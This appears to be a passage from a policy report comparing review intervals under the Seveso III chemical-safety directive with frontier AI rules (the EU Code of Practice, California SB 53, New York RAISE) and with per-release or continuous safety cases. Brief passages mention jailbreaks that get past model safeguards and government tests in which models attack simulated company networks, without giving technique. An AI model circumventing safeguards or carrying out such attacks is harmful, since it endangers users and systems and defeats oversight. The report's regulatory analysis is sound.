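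None of the 11 points covered smoke. A fixed list can only cover what its drafters thought of, and the government had to extend this one after the accident, with a decree and a ministerial order in September 2020.

The first addition requires the operator, at every five-year review, to list proven technologies that suit the site and could significantly improve its control of risks at an economically acceptable cost. The operator ranks them by the probability, severity and speed of the accidents they would help to avoid, and by cost relative to the gain in safety. It must then announce which ones it will adopt and by when. In the draft decree it put out for consultation, the French government described its Lubrizol provisions as additions to what the directive requires.

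The authority decided not to publish guidance on the ranking because it wanted each operator to think about its own site. That probably helps at companies with strong engineering teams. But a small operator may not know what is on the market, and inspectors will have no common list for checking that a ranking is complete.

The second addition is a list, in the safety report, of the products that a large fire could release, ranked by quantity and by toxicity, including toxicity to the environment. Ineris' *Produits de décomposition en cas d'incendie* explains that the list has to cover what containers and buildings would add to the smoke. Tillier and colleagues say it is meant to help the emergency services work out how toxic the smoke could be for responders and residents, and what the ash might contain.

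The rule on smoke has applied to new and updated reports since 1 January 2023. The government considered the matter urgent, so it required all upper-tier operators to send the list to the prefect by 30 June 2025, whether or not a review was due, and to update their emergency plans by the same date. Under the five-year cycle alone, a site that finished its review in December 2022 could have waited until December 2027 to write its list.

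Upper-tier operators must also now test their internal emergency plans every year instead of every three years, so an operator will normally have about five exercises to learn from under point 9 instead of one or two. Inspectors can ask for the findings and recommendations of the site's insurer, which has its own money at stake and may have noticed things the operator left out.

### Ineris's assessment

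Tillier and colleagues prefer the review notice to the automatic revision it replaced, partly because the notice covers matters that a French safety report leaves out, such as the history of inspections and the results of emergency exercises. Under the old system, an operator could revise its report thoroughly without considering why recent exercises had gone badly.

The other reason is workload, since a notice is a few dozen pages long and a full report is a few hundred. If little has changed, the notice saves time for the authority and for the company's safety staff, who are often overloaded, although inspectors may still have to visit the site to check what the operator has written. If a lot has changed, the operator has to write the notice as well as a new report. The authority then has two documents to read, but the notice explains what is different in the report, so the extra work for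 the authority may be small.

The paper bases this argument on how the procedure works. It does not count how many notices have led to revisions or measure the hours saved. Ineris also advises the ministry that designed the procedure, but its staff openly acknowledge two weaknesses, which they attribute to five-year reviews in general, with or without a notice.

No rule explicitly obliges operators to redo the risk analysis. Redoing it would mean going back to the original tables or "bow ties" (diagrams that show an accident's causes on one side and its consequences on the other, with the safety measures in between). A group of people who know the plant would check whether each event, cause and safety measure is still realistic, and look for new ones. Point 11 only requires the operator to consider the risk analysis in light of the other ten points, which is a much smaller task. An operator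 could confirm that every known accident is still under control without asking what else might go wrong. Ineris recommends redoing the analysis at least at every five-year review and, better still, updating it with each change to the plant. It accepts that this can take a lot of time, but argues that everyone in the group comes away with a clear idea of what could happen and what each safety device is for.

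The second weakness concerns the report as a whole, which Ineris thinks should be a working document that people on site use for inspections, emergency planning and monitoring safety measures. A review every five years can sum up what has changed well, but constant upkeep would suit a working document better. This is close to the "living safety report" that Beals favoured for Britain, but Tillier and colleagues do not estimate what constant upkeep would cost. If the review notice is mainly a summary, its value depends on what operators do between reviews, when the test for a significant change determines what they have to look at.

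### How each state defines a significant change

France defines a significant change in almost the same words as the directive. Since 2020 it has treated such a change as a substantial modification, which requires a public inquiry. The same applies to a change that would move a site from the lower tier to the upper. Smaller, notable modifications go through a separate procedure. Operators cannot hold these back until the review notice, although the notice must take them into account.

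German federal law defines an accident-relevant change (*störfallrelevante Änderung*) as one that could significantly affect the hazards of major accidents, or could move a site between the tiers in either direction. The definition, in Section 3(5b) of the Federal Immission Control Act (reproduced in Haufe's *Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz § 3 Begriffsbestimmungen*), follows the directive closely and contains no percentage threshold.

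The more detailed tests come from *Vollzugsfragen zur Umsetzung der Seveso-III-RL im BImSchG und 12. BImSchV* (2018), by LAI, a working group of the federal and state authorities. LAI wants authorities to interpret "accident-relevant change" broadly. The possibility of significant effects is enough, and improvements count as well as deteriorations, so closing part of a plant can qualify. A change of owner does not. The authority compares the plan with the permit, not with the site's recent operation, so an operator whose permit allows 40 tonnes can go from 30 to 32 without making a change in the legal sense.

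Some accident-relevant changes also need a permit. Under section 16a of the Act, in the text from gesetze.legal's *§ 16a BImSchG*, this happens if the change takes the plant inside the appropriate safety distance from its neighbours for the first time, if it cuts further into a distance that is already too short, or if it significantly increases the hazard. LAI gives six signs of a significant increase:

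- a new substance that could do more harm than those already on site, or a new kind of danger
- operating conditions, such as pressure or temperature, closer to the critical range
- an increase of more than 10% in the quantity or flow of listed substances
- a different process or type of storage that needs different safety measures
- less distance between safety-relevant parts of the plant and the neighbours
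- changes to the measures that prevent or limit accidents

The list is open-ended, and an increase counts only if the change affects neighbouring homes, public buildings, major transport routes or other places that the Act protects. The 10% is a guide figure, which LAI takes as a share of the lower-tier threshold for the substance, not of the stock on site. LAI warns that the right cut-off can also be much smaller or much larger.

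Unlike the directive and Britain, Germany does not let operators start work as soon as they have informed the authority. They can go ahead with an ordinary change if they hear nothing for a month after submitting complete documents, as LAI's *Vollzugshinweise zur Nutzung der Möglichkeit von Anzeigeverfahren* (2025) explains. For an accident-relevant change, the authority has two months to examine the plan, and an operator that does not need a permit must still wait for the authority's consent.

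Italian law sorts changes by their effect on the existing level of major-accident risk. Annex D of Legislative Decree 105/2015, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Individuazione di modifiche di impianti, di depositi, di processi* (2015), lists changes that could worsen that risk and changes that do not. It puts all other changes in a third category and sets the operator's duties for each type. Regions can build on these categories. In Emilia-Romagna, for example, an operator must submit a technical sheet before making a change that worsens the risk under Annex D.

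Italy had already put numbers on this idea in a decree of 9 August 2000, under its previous Seveso law. According to the text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, an operator could make some changes if it sent the authority and the provincial fire service its own declaration that they would not worsen the risk. It also had to declare that the design and the work met good professional standards. The declaration covered increases of less than 10% in a listed substance across the whole plant or depot, or less than 20% in a single vessel that the operator had already identified as a possible source of a major accident. Operators today must use the limits in Annex D instead.

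### Two more tonnes of chlorine

Suppose a site stores 30 tonnes of chlorine in two tanks, the most its permit allows. The operator wants to fill each tank to 16 tonnes instead of 15, which would raise the stock by 2 tonnes, or 6.7%. A large release could reach nearby homes.

| | Italy (2000 figures) | Germany | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the test measures | Increase as a share of the stock | Increase as a share of the lower-tier threshold, with other signs | Effect on the risk, as the operator judges it |
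| Limit | 10% for the plant, 20% for one vessel | About 1 tonne (10% of 10 tonnes), not binding | None |
| This change | 6.7% for the plant and for each tank | 2 tonnes | Open to argument |
| Next step | Operator declares that the risk is no worse | Probably a permit, and at least the authority's consent | Review before the change if it is significant, otherwise nothing until the next review |

The German 10% test helps determine whether the operator needs a permit, while the British test determines whether it must first review its safety report. Even so, the same 2 tonnes would bring very different amounts of scrutiny. In Italy the operator could do the sum in a minute and send its declaration, but in Germany it would have to wait for the authority's decision, even if no permit turned out to be necessary.

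The British operator has the hardest question to answer, which is whether the risk has changed enough to need different safety measures. It has to check how far a release of 16 tonnes would spread compared with 15, and whether the gas detectors and leak containment equipment could still cope. It could reasonably decide that nothing important has changed, and then the authority might not hear about the 2 tonnes until the next five-year review. Another engineer looking at the same tanks could decide that the safety report needs a review before the change goes ahead.

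The numerical tests are better here because the operator and the inspector will get the same answer, before anyone does a risk assessment. An inspector who finds 34 tonnes on a site that declared an increase to 32 does not have to argue about the meaning of "significant". A manager who would rather not do a review also has less room to convince himself that none is needed.

But a lot depends on what the percentage refers to. With a limit of 10% of the stock, a site holding 300 tonnes of chlorine could add almost 30 tonnes, which is more than the 25 tonnes that put a whole site in the upper tier. The German guide amount for the same site is still 1 tonne, a third of one percent of its stock, and an increase that small is unlikely to make much difference. LAI therefore treats the figure as only a guide, which lets the authority use common sense but leaves the operator with less certainty.

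Small increases can also add up to a large one. If the Italian operator added 2 tonnes every year for five years and compared each increase with the previous year's stock, every step would be below 7%, but the site would end up with 40 tonnes instead of 30. German authorities avoid most of this problem by measuring increases from the permit. For ordinary changes, the 2025 LAI guidance also forbids operators to split an expansion into several notifications to stay below a permit threshold.

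A quantity limit also misses changes that don't affect the quantity. An operator can move a tank closer to houses, replace a valve with one that fails open, or cut the night shift from four people to two, and the stock will still be 30 tonnes. The other German signs cover the first two changes, at least where they affect homes or other protected places. Of the tests compared here, only the British rule on safety management systems plainly covers the staffing cut.

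The French review notice could catch some changes that a numerical test misses, because point 7 requires the operator to add up its modifications, including the small ones. However, if the first extra 2 tonnes arrived just after a review, the operator might not do this until almost five years later.

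## The case for applying the same design to frontier AI with shorter intervals

The best argument for using the Seveso design for frontier AI is that lawmakers have already adopted much of it. The European Union, California and New York have each introduced rules that require developers of the most capable models to review their safety documents by a set date, and to act sooner after certain events. The intervals are much shorter than the directive's five years. Companies must review their safety frameworks every year, and in the European Union they must also update the report on a leading model every six months.

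The European drafters do not mention Seveso among their reasons. They probably arrived at a similar design because AI companies, like chemical operators, keep changing what their safety documents describe.

These rules are only modest evidence that the design works. California's have applied since January 2026, so the first yearly reviews are due around the end of that year, and New York's start in January 2027. New York also modelled its law on California's, so the two states did not choose the design independently.

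### Europe: one year for the framework, six months for leading models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", in effect the most advanced models on the market. The European Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 as one way to meet these duties, but companies may also comply by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement to follow a year later.

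The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on severe risks, with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. The experts assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign it agree to keep two documents up to date: a safety framework, which covers the whole company's approach to risk, and a Model Report, which covers a single model or several that make sense only together. Both go to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies.

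Under the Code, a company must review its framework every 12 months, counting from the day it puts a model on the market. It must do so earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate, that it is failing to follow the framework, or that either is about to happen. The Code's examples of such grounds include a material change in how the company develops its models, a safeguard that has become much less effective, and serious incidents or near misses that suggest a model's risks are unacceptable. An incident or near miss involving another company's similar model can also trigger an early review.

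In the review, the company checks whether the framework suits its models as they are now and as it expects them to be over the next 12 months. It also checks whether it has followed the framework, and must record any lapses and the reasons for them. If it then updates the framework, it must add a note of what changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

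Like the directive, the Code separates the review from the update and leaves a similar gap. Companies must send the AI Office their framework and its updates, but the Code does not mention notifying the office of a review that changed nothing. Britain closed this gap for chemical sites by requiring written notice of such reviews, and the AI Office could ask for the same.

Before releasing a model, the company must explain in detail in a Model Report why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the company has grounds to update the report.

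Seveso has no equivalent of this list. One would have helped at the storage terminal that Stoker described, where the old valve closed when it lost its air supply but its replacement opened. If the safety report had listed "the tank valves close if the air supply fails" among the conditions it relied on, the engineer ordering the new valve could have checked it against that condition. An AI company could write that its conclusion depends on the model being unable to correct its own mistakes in a long laboratory procedure, and then keep testing for that ability.

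The other grounds for an update are a material change in the model's abilities or tendencies, in what it has access to, or in how people use it; a serious incident or near miss with the model or a similar one; and developments that make the earlier tests look unreliable or out of date. The last is close to the directive's rule on new technical knowledge. In each case, an update is due if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its explanation has been materially undermined.

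Under the Code, the company normally has a "reasonable" time to finish the update after it learns of the problem. But if the cause is a deliberate change to the model, it must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before it offers the changed model on the market. Article 11 of the directive similarly requires a plant operator to review its safety report before making a change such as adding a second chlorine tank.

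There is also a fixed date. If the model is among the company's most capable on the market, the company must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, except in three cases:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources have not changed since the last report
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts, under the Code's criteria, as similarly safe to or safer than a reference model, for every risk the company has identified

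The exceptions make this date weaker than the five-year review, which an operator must carry out even if the plant has not changed. Suppose users find a reliable way to get round a model's refusal to discuss nerve agents. The model has not changed, so the company can claim the first exception and skip the six-monthly update. It should still update the report because a safeguard has failed, but that depends on somebody noticing the failure and admitting that it matters. Otherwise the problem may last until the yearly review of the framework.

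### California and New York: the law sets the date, companies choose most of the events

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they must review the framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

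Under Seveso, a "modification" is a change to the plant that requires the operator to review its safety report, whereas California's 30-day rule applies when the developer changes the document itself. Read literally, the California rule would let a company relax a threshold on 1 May, release a model under it on 10 May, and publish the revised framework with its reasons on 31 May. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the law does not define "material modification", so companies also have some room to decide which edits they must explain.

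California covers changes to a model in a separate document, the transparency report. A developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer may put all this in the technical document it already publishes with a model, so the duty need not add much paperwork.

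The law does not list events that require an early review of the framework. The framework must describe any criteria that trigger updates, and how the developer decides that a model has been modified enough to need a new transparency report. An analysis for a California Assembly committee described the bill as a light-touch approach that relies on transparency and sets no particular standards for the companies' plans. A company is therefore free to choose lenient criteria, but it must publish them, apart from permitted redactions, and comply with its own framework. For example, a company that writes "we will review after any successful theft of model weights" is legally bound to do so.

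Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The default interval is three months, the shortest in any of these rules. The summaries cover a period that a transparency report can miss, because a company may use a model for its own research for months before releasing it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has almost the same provisions. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains the same yearly review, 30-day deadline for publishing material modifications, and requirement to publish a report before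 or when deploying a new or substantially modified model. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Every developer of such a model must publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents, but only those with revenues above $500 million a year must also have a framework, summarise their risk assessments and report on internal use.

California and New York both let a developer replace the three-monthly summaries with another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the schedule and informs the state in writing, whereas in New York a new office within the Department of Financial Services has to agree to it. This small difference could matter in practice, because a company that wanted to report once a year would need approval only in New York.

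New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, or earlier if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. Of the AI provisions described here, this one follows the Seveso pattern most closely, but the statement covers only matters such as addresses, major shareholders and contact details. The office can make further rules, and it may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks.

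### A federal law could replace the state rules

By late September 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding either state's rules. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to evaluate whether state AI laws conflict with federal objectives, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* warned that this could lead to federal review or litigation over laws such as the RAISE Act. But six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

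Two proposals in Congress would have more direct effects. A draft called the Great American AI Act would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Lawyers at DLA Piper thought it could override three state laws on frontier developers (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The same two lead sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, then introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would require companies to publish a framework and undergo an annual independent audit of their compliance with it, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, adds that companies would have to publish a report before deploying a new or substantially modified model, and that the largest would face continuing outside assessment.

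If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the state rules might disappear, but companies would still have a yearly deadline and a duty triggered by changes to the model. The sponsors seem less settled on the interval. Their June draft called for audits every six months, according to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Neither proposal was moving quickly. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. Later that month, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) described a measure on electricity costs as the only AI legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections.

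### The rules side by side

| Rule | Longest interval | Events that require action sooner | Before or after the change | Who is told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seveso III: safety report | 5 years | Major accident on site, new facts or knowledge, significant modification | Before a modification, after an accident or new knowledge | Competent authority, if there is an update |
| EU Code: safety framework | 12 months | Reasonable grounds to think the framework, or the company's adherence to it, is or will be materially undermined | Either, since the grounds can be a foreseeable change | AI Office, within 5 business days of a confirmed update |
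| EU Code: Model Report | 6 months for the most capable models, with three exceptions | Material changes to the model or its use, incidents and near misses, doubts about earlier tests | Before release if the change is deliberate, otherwise within a reasonable time | AI Office, within 5 business days of a confirmed update |
| California and New York: safety framework | 1 year | Whatever criteria the company has set itself | After: publication within 30 days of a material modification to the framework | The public |
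| California and New York: transparency report | None | New or substantially modified model | Before or at deployment | The public |
| California and New York: summaries on internal use | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | None listed, though the company sends updates as appropriate | Not tied to a change | A state office |

Over five years, a chemical operator whose site never changed would have to review its safety report once. In addition to producing its Model Reports, an AI company covered by all these rules would review its framework five times and, on the default schedule, send each state up to 20 summaries on internal use.

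The table also shows that the state laws copy only part of the Seveso design. They set the timing of the framework and the transparency report, but they require a company to review its framework after an accident, a near miss or new research only if the company has made that its own rule. Developers must still report serious incidents to the state, within 72 hours in New York. The Code is much closer to the Seveso design, because roughly the same events trigger a review as under the directive, and it also requires an assessment before a planned change.

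### An example: new tools and longer thinking, with no retraining

Suppose a company has signed the Code and counts as a large developer under both state laws. On 1 March 2027 it releases its most capable model, its first under the Code, with a Model Report and a transparency report. The model can only write text and spends at most a minute on each answer. In June the company wants to let it browse the web, run its own programs and work on a problem for up to an hour. The company does not retrain the model, so the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, stay the same.

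The risks may change. In March the model could describe how to break into a computer network but could not attempt it. With the new tools it can attempt an attack, read the error message and try something else, and an hour gives it time for many attempts. A chemical company would face a similar question if it ran the same substance through the same reactor at a higher pressure with new pipework. Article 11 would require it to review its safety report before making the change if the consequences could be significant.

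Under the Code, the company almost certainly has to carry out the full risk assessment and update the Model Report before it makes the new version available. The Code lists extra tools and more computing power per answer as examples of how a model's abilities can change materially. A slightly longer time limit might not be enough to require a new assessment. If the assessment shows that the risks are no longer acceptable, the company has to add safeguards or hold back the change, and then assess the model again.

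The AI Office may still receive the updated report after the company has released the change. If the company confirms the report on Friday 11 June and releases the change on Monday 14 June, it has until Friday 18 June to give the AI Office the report. The Code also allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company sends a shorter interim report straight away. Seveso is stricter on this point because a chemical operator has to inform the authority before the modification.

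The June update also moves the deadline for the next six-monthly update from 1 September 2027 to mid-December, because the six months now run from the new report. The framework review remains due by 1 March 2028, unless the change reveals a gap in the framework itself. That could easily happen if the company wrote its tests for a model that only answers questions and has no method for judging one that works alone for an hour.

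In California and New York, the company must publish a new transparency report if adding the new tools creates a "substantially modified version" of the model, and its own framework has to explain how it decides. One company might count any change that raises the model's scores on its tests of dangerous abilities, and would have to publish the report by 14 June. Another might count only further training, and could release the new tools without a report.

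The second company could support its argument with New York's definition of a frontier model, which counts the computing power used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to an earlier model. These all seem to be changes a developer makes to the model itself, which suggests that the drafters had training in mind. The argument is not conclusive, because the definition determines which models the law covers, not when a covered model needs a new report.

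If no report is due, the state laws may not require any assessment of the June change in particular. The yearly review will come round, but it concerns the framework, and a company could find its framework perfectly adequate without asking what this model can now do. (A company that kept telling the public that its model could not carry out attacks might break the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.)

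The company could close the gap by specifying, in one sentence of its framework, that new tools or a large increase in computing power per answer count as a substantial modification. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows that a single document can draw on both the Code and SB 53. A company that assesses the June change for Europe will already have most of what it needs for an American report.

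### Why have a fixed date as well as events

The chairs who led the drafting of the Code recommended that the Commission review the safety chapter at regular intervals, such as every two years, so that companies would know when to expect changes. Emergency updates would be possible only in very rare cases. This recommendation was about the rules, not companies' frameworks, but some of the reasoning carries over. A company that knows its review is due in March can book outside evaluators and computing time, and the AI Office can plan to have staff free to read the result.

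They put more emphasis on scheduled reviews than HSE, which wants chemical operators to review on each change and treats the five-year date as a backstop. That makes sense for rules, since companies cannot easily comply with a text that changes whenever something happens. A safety document describes a model that its developer is changing, so HSE's priorities probably suit it better, as long as there is still a fixed review date as a backstop.

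The backstop is most useful for small changes. Suppose a company connects its model to one new service a month: a calendar, then email, a code editor, online payments, cloud storage and finally other AI agents. The company could reasonably judge each step too small to be "material", so none would trigger an update. Yet after six months the model can read a message, write a program in response and pay for a server to run it on. The Code's six-monthly update should catch this, because the exemption applies only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access have not changed. Since the exemption does not say "materially" changed, these small changes are enough to lose it.

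A review on a fixed date can also uncover failures that produce no event. For example, a team under pressure might twice skip the extra tests that its company's framework promises at certain stages of training. If nothing goes wrong, there is no incident to investigate and no new fact about the model. The Code's yearly review would still find the skipped tests if the company does it honestly, because the company has to list each case in which it did not follow the framework.

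Outsiders can also check a date much more easily than they can tell whether a company's staff had "reasonable grounds" to doubt its framework. Anyone can see that the published version is 14 months old and ask whether it has been reviewed since. In the findings of New York's bill, lawmakers noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information. A common yearly deadline stops a company from publishing a framework and leaving it unreviewed, though it will not make the documents equally good.

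The reasons for also reviewing after events are more familiar. The New York findings argue that prompt reports of serious incidents alert public authorities to emerging risks while they can still respond, which a yearly review cannot do. The Code's recitals justify keeping records in advance because information about what led to an incident is often scattered and may be lost by the time a company realises something serious has happened. This is also a good reason to start a review soon after an incident, before logs are overwritten and staff move to other projects.

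Shorter intervals cost more, and chemical companies already complain about the work of reviewing a report every five years. The Code limits the cost by letting companies keep the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, and by matching the level of detail to the risk. France made a similar choice when it replaced the automatic rewriting of safety reports with a shorter review notice. Companies with revenues above $500 million should be able to afford a yearly review that mostly confirms last year's work.

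None of these reasons determines how long the interval should be, and the Code's recitals do not explain why it should be 12 months for a framework and six for a Model Report. Regulators could work it out from experience by looking at how much new information each scheduled review brings, as Beals suggested for chemical sites. If the AI Office keeps learning important things from six-monthly updates, and nobody could have recognised those things as events at the time, six months is too long.

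## The case for reviewing at every release or continuously instead

Some researchers expect the safety argument for an AI model to start going out of date as soon as the developer finishes it, so they would not set a fixed review interval at all. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that developers keep retraining their models, refreshing the data and connecting new tools, and that any of these changes can invalidate earlier evidence.

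A yearly review looks slow from this point of view. The two alternatives are to require a new safety case before every release, or to keep one safety case and continuously check it against measurements of the model in use.

### How many releases fit into one interval

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a table of models with their release dates and their scores on a scale that combines many benchmarks. The table runs to 13 August 2026, and the counts below cover the six months and the year up to that date. Models that a company released on the same day count as one release.

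| Interval | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | New record score by any company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| One year | 9 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Five years, at the same pace | 45 | 50 | 45 | 35 |

The counts include small, cheap models and leave out any that Epoch did not score. The bottom row multiplies the year's count by five, which is probably too low if companies keep speeding up. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, a personal newsletter, counted only flagship models. In 2026, up to mid-July, the average gap between releases was 35 days at OpenAI and 29 at Anthropic, or about 10 and 13 flagships a year, down from gaps of 103 and 116 days in 2024. Segreto doubts that the gaps can keep halving, because part of the speed-up came from a one-time switch from one big yearly model to frequent small improvements.

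Five years is clearly too long between reviews. If OpenAI had written a framework on the day it released GPT-4, 14 March 2023, its five-year review would be due in March 2028. It is harder to tell whether the yearly and six-monthly intervals in the current rules are also too long, and a count of releases can't settle it because releases differ so much. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon was its fourth model in seven weeks, a pace of about 30 a year. But according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon scored 61 on the firm's index, only one point more than the previous model, and was mainly cheaper and faster. Earlier in the year, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported on a run of models from Google's quick, low-cost line while its flagship had still not appeared. A full review of each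 of these models would often have found little new.

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and opened access to GPT-6 Astra 56 days later, on 3 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The gap is 69 days if counted from the limited preview of Sol that OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced on 26 June.

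The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, later had both models attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra broke through in every completed run and Sol in none. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so an attacker with the public version would probably do worse. The gap was smaller on a benchmark of complete attacks, where Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra an average success rate of 59%, against 27% for Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, the hardest level in another set of tests, which used real software and hardware.

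If OpenAI had reviewed its safety framework on the day it released Sol, a yearly schedule would put the next review in July 2027. By 17 November 2026, 131 days after Sol's release, OpenAI had released at least three more models: Astra, the smaller model in OpenAI's *GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra.

That does not prove that the framework would have been out of date, because a good framework covers models that do not exist yet. Before Astra, OpenAI's framework already defined a "Critical" level for hacking ability, which a model reaches if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. While Astra was still in preparation, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level, and at the release OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach it.

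Tests seem to go out of date faster than thresholds. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended network. AISI then built harder networks, and by 1 December two models had beaten the hardest. If a company had named "The Last Ones" in April as its test for dangerous hacking, by the autumn the test could no longer have distinguished a worrying model from an extremely worrying one. A yearly review might not have replaced it until the following April.

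### When the risk changes and the model stays the same

A review at every release would deal with much of the speed problem, but it would miss changes that happen between releases. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* lists some of them. People find clever jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), new routes to harm appear, and the steps of an attack that don't involve AI may get easier, for example if laboratory equipment becomes cheaper.

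Unlike a faulty valve at one chemical plant, a jailbreak can spread quickly to everyone who uses a model. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which OpenAI addressed before launch. If an outsider had found it a month after launch and posted it online, anyone could have used it that same evening, even though OpenAI hadn't changed the model.

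Models process text in small units called tokens, and users pay by the token. When AISI ran "The Last Ones", it plotted how many of the 32 steps each model completed against the number of tokens it had used, up to 100 million. An attacker who can afford 500 million tokens can keep going. As tokens get cheaper, more people can afford to go past the point where the testers stopped.

A company can put an existing model to a new use. On 29 September 2026, 26 days after the release of Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to its safety document to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works without anyone watching raises questions that do not come up when a person reads every answer. A rule that required updates only for new models would not have required this appendix.

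A model can change while keeping the same name. The news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes how a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, while the earlier one completed it in three. With only ten attempts each, that difference could be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the newer checkpoint's three successes in ten attempts on a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had solved.

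Companies sometimes change a model by accident. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT and mistakenly shortened a third, the "Extended" one. It fixed the mistake on 4 February, 25 days after the original change, according to its release notes. Less thinking time probably makes a model less dangerous, so this mistake was harmless for safety. Lengthening the thinking time by mistake would have given users a more capable model than the one the company had assessed, and no review before the change could have caught it, because nobody had planned the change.

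A company can't review its safety document in response to an ability it doesn't know about. Developers mostly test for the dangers they have thought of. In Zero Energy, the models found attack paths that AISI had not intended when it built the network. If the people who design a test can't predict what a model will find in it, a developer can easily release a model with an ability that none of its tests cover. Nothing then prompts a review until a user discovers that ability.

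The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a more basic problem. Developers now train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. Because the model is frozen, a test result still applies a month later. If models start to learn from their users, the model people use on Friday will no longer be quite the one the company tested on Monday. A rule that requires a review at every release would also lose its trigger, since a model that changes a little every day may never have a next release.

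### Before the release

A company can also use a model internally for some time before selling it. OpenAI had not yet released Astra when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model, but Astra was already on the company's systems. Somebody could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could do damage while working as an agent inside the company's network.

The three-monthly summaries for California and New York cover this period, but they can come too late. OpenAI went from one flagship model to the next in only 56 days, so a model could go into internal use, reach the public and be replaced as the company's best model between two summaries.

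The company's own framework is the main protection at this stage. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies schedule evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that a safety case can also inform decisions about internal use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises existing work on AI safety cases for focusing mainly on deployment, when managing risk requires care throughout a system's life.

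The Seveso design is stricter on this point than the AI rules that resemble it. A chemical site reaches the upper tier because of the substances it holds, and chlorine that the operator keeps for its own use counts in full. A lawmaker who copied this would start the duty when the company's staff begin to use a model, and the release would then be one more change to review.

### A new safety case for every release

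Aviation, nuclear power and other industries where accidents can kill many people already use safety cases. *Safety Cases Explained* contrasts them with ordinary testing, in which a tester looks for problems and reports any that turn up. A developer who writes a safety case has to show that the system is safe. Article 5 of the Seveso directive requires the same of the operator of a chemical site.

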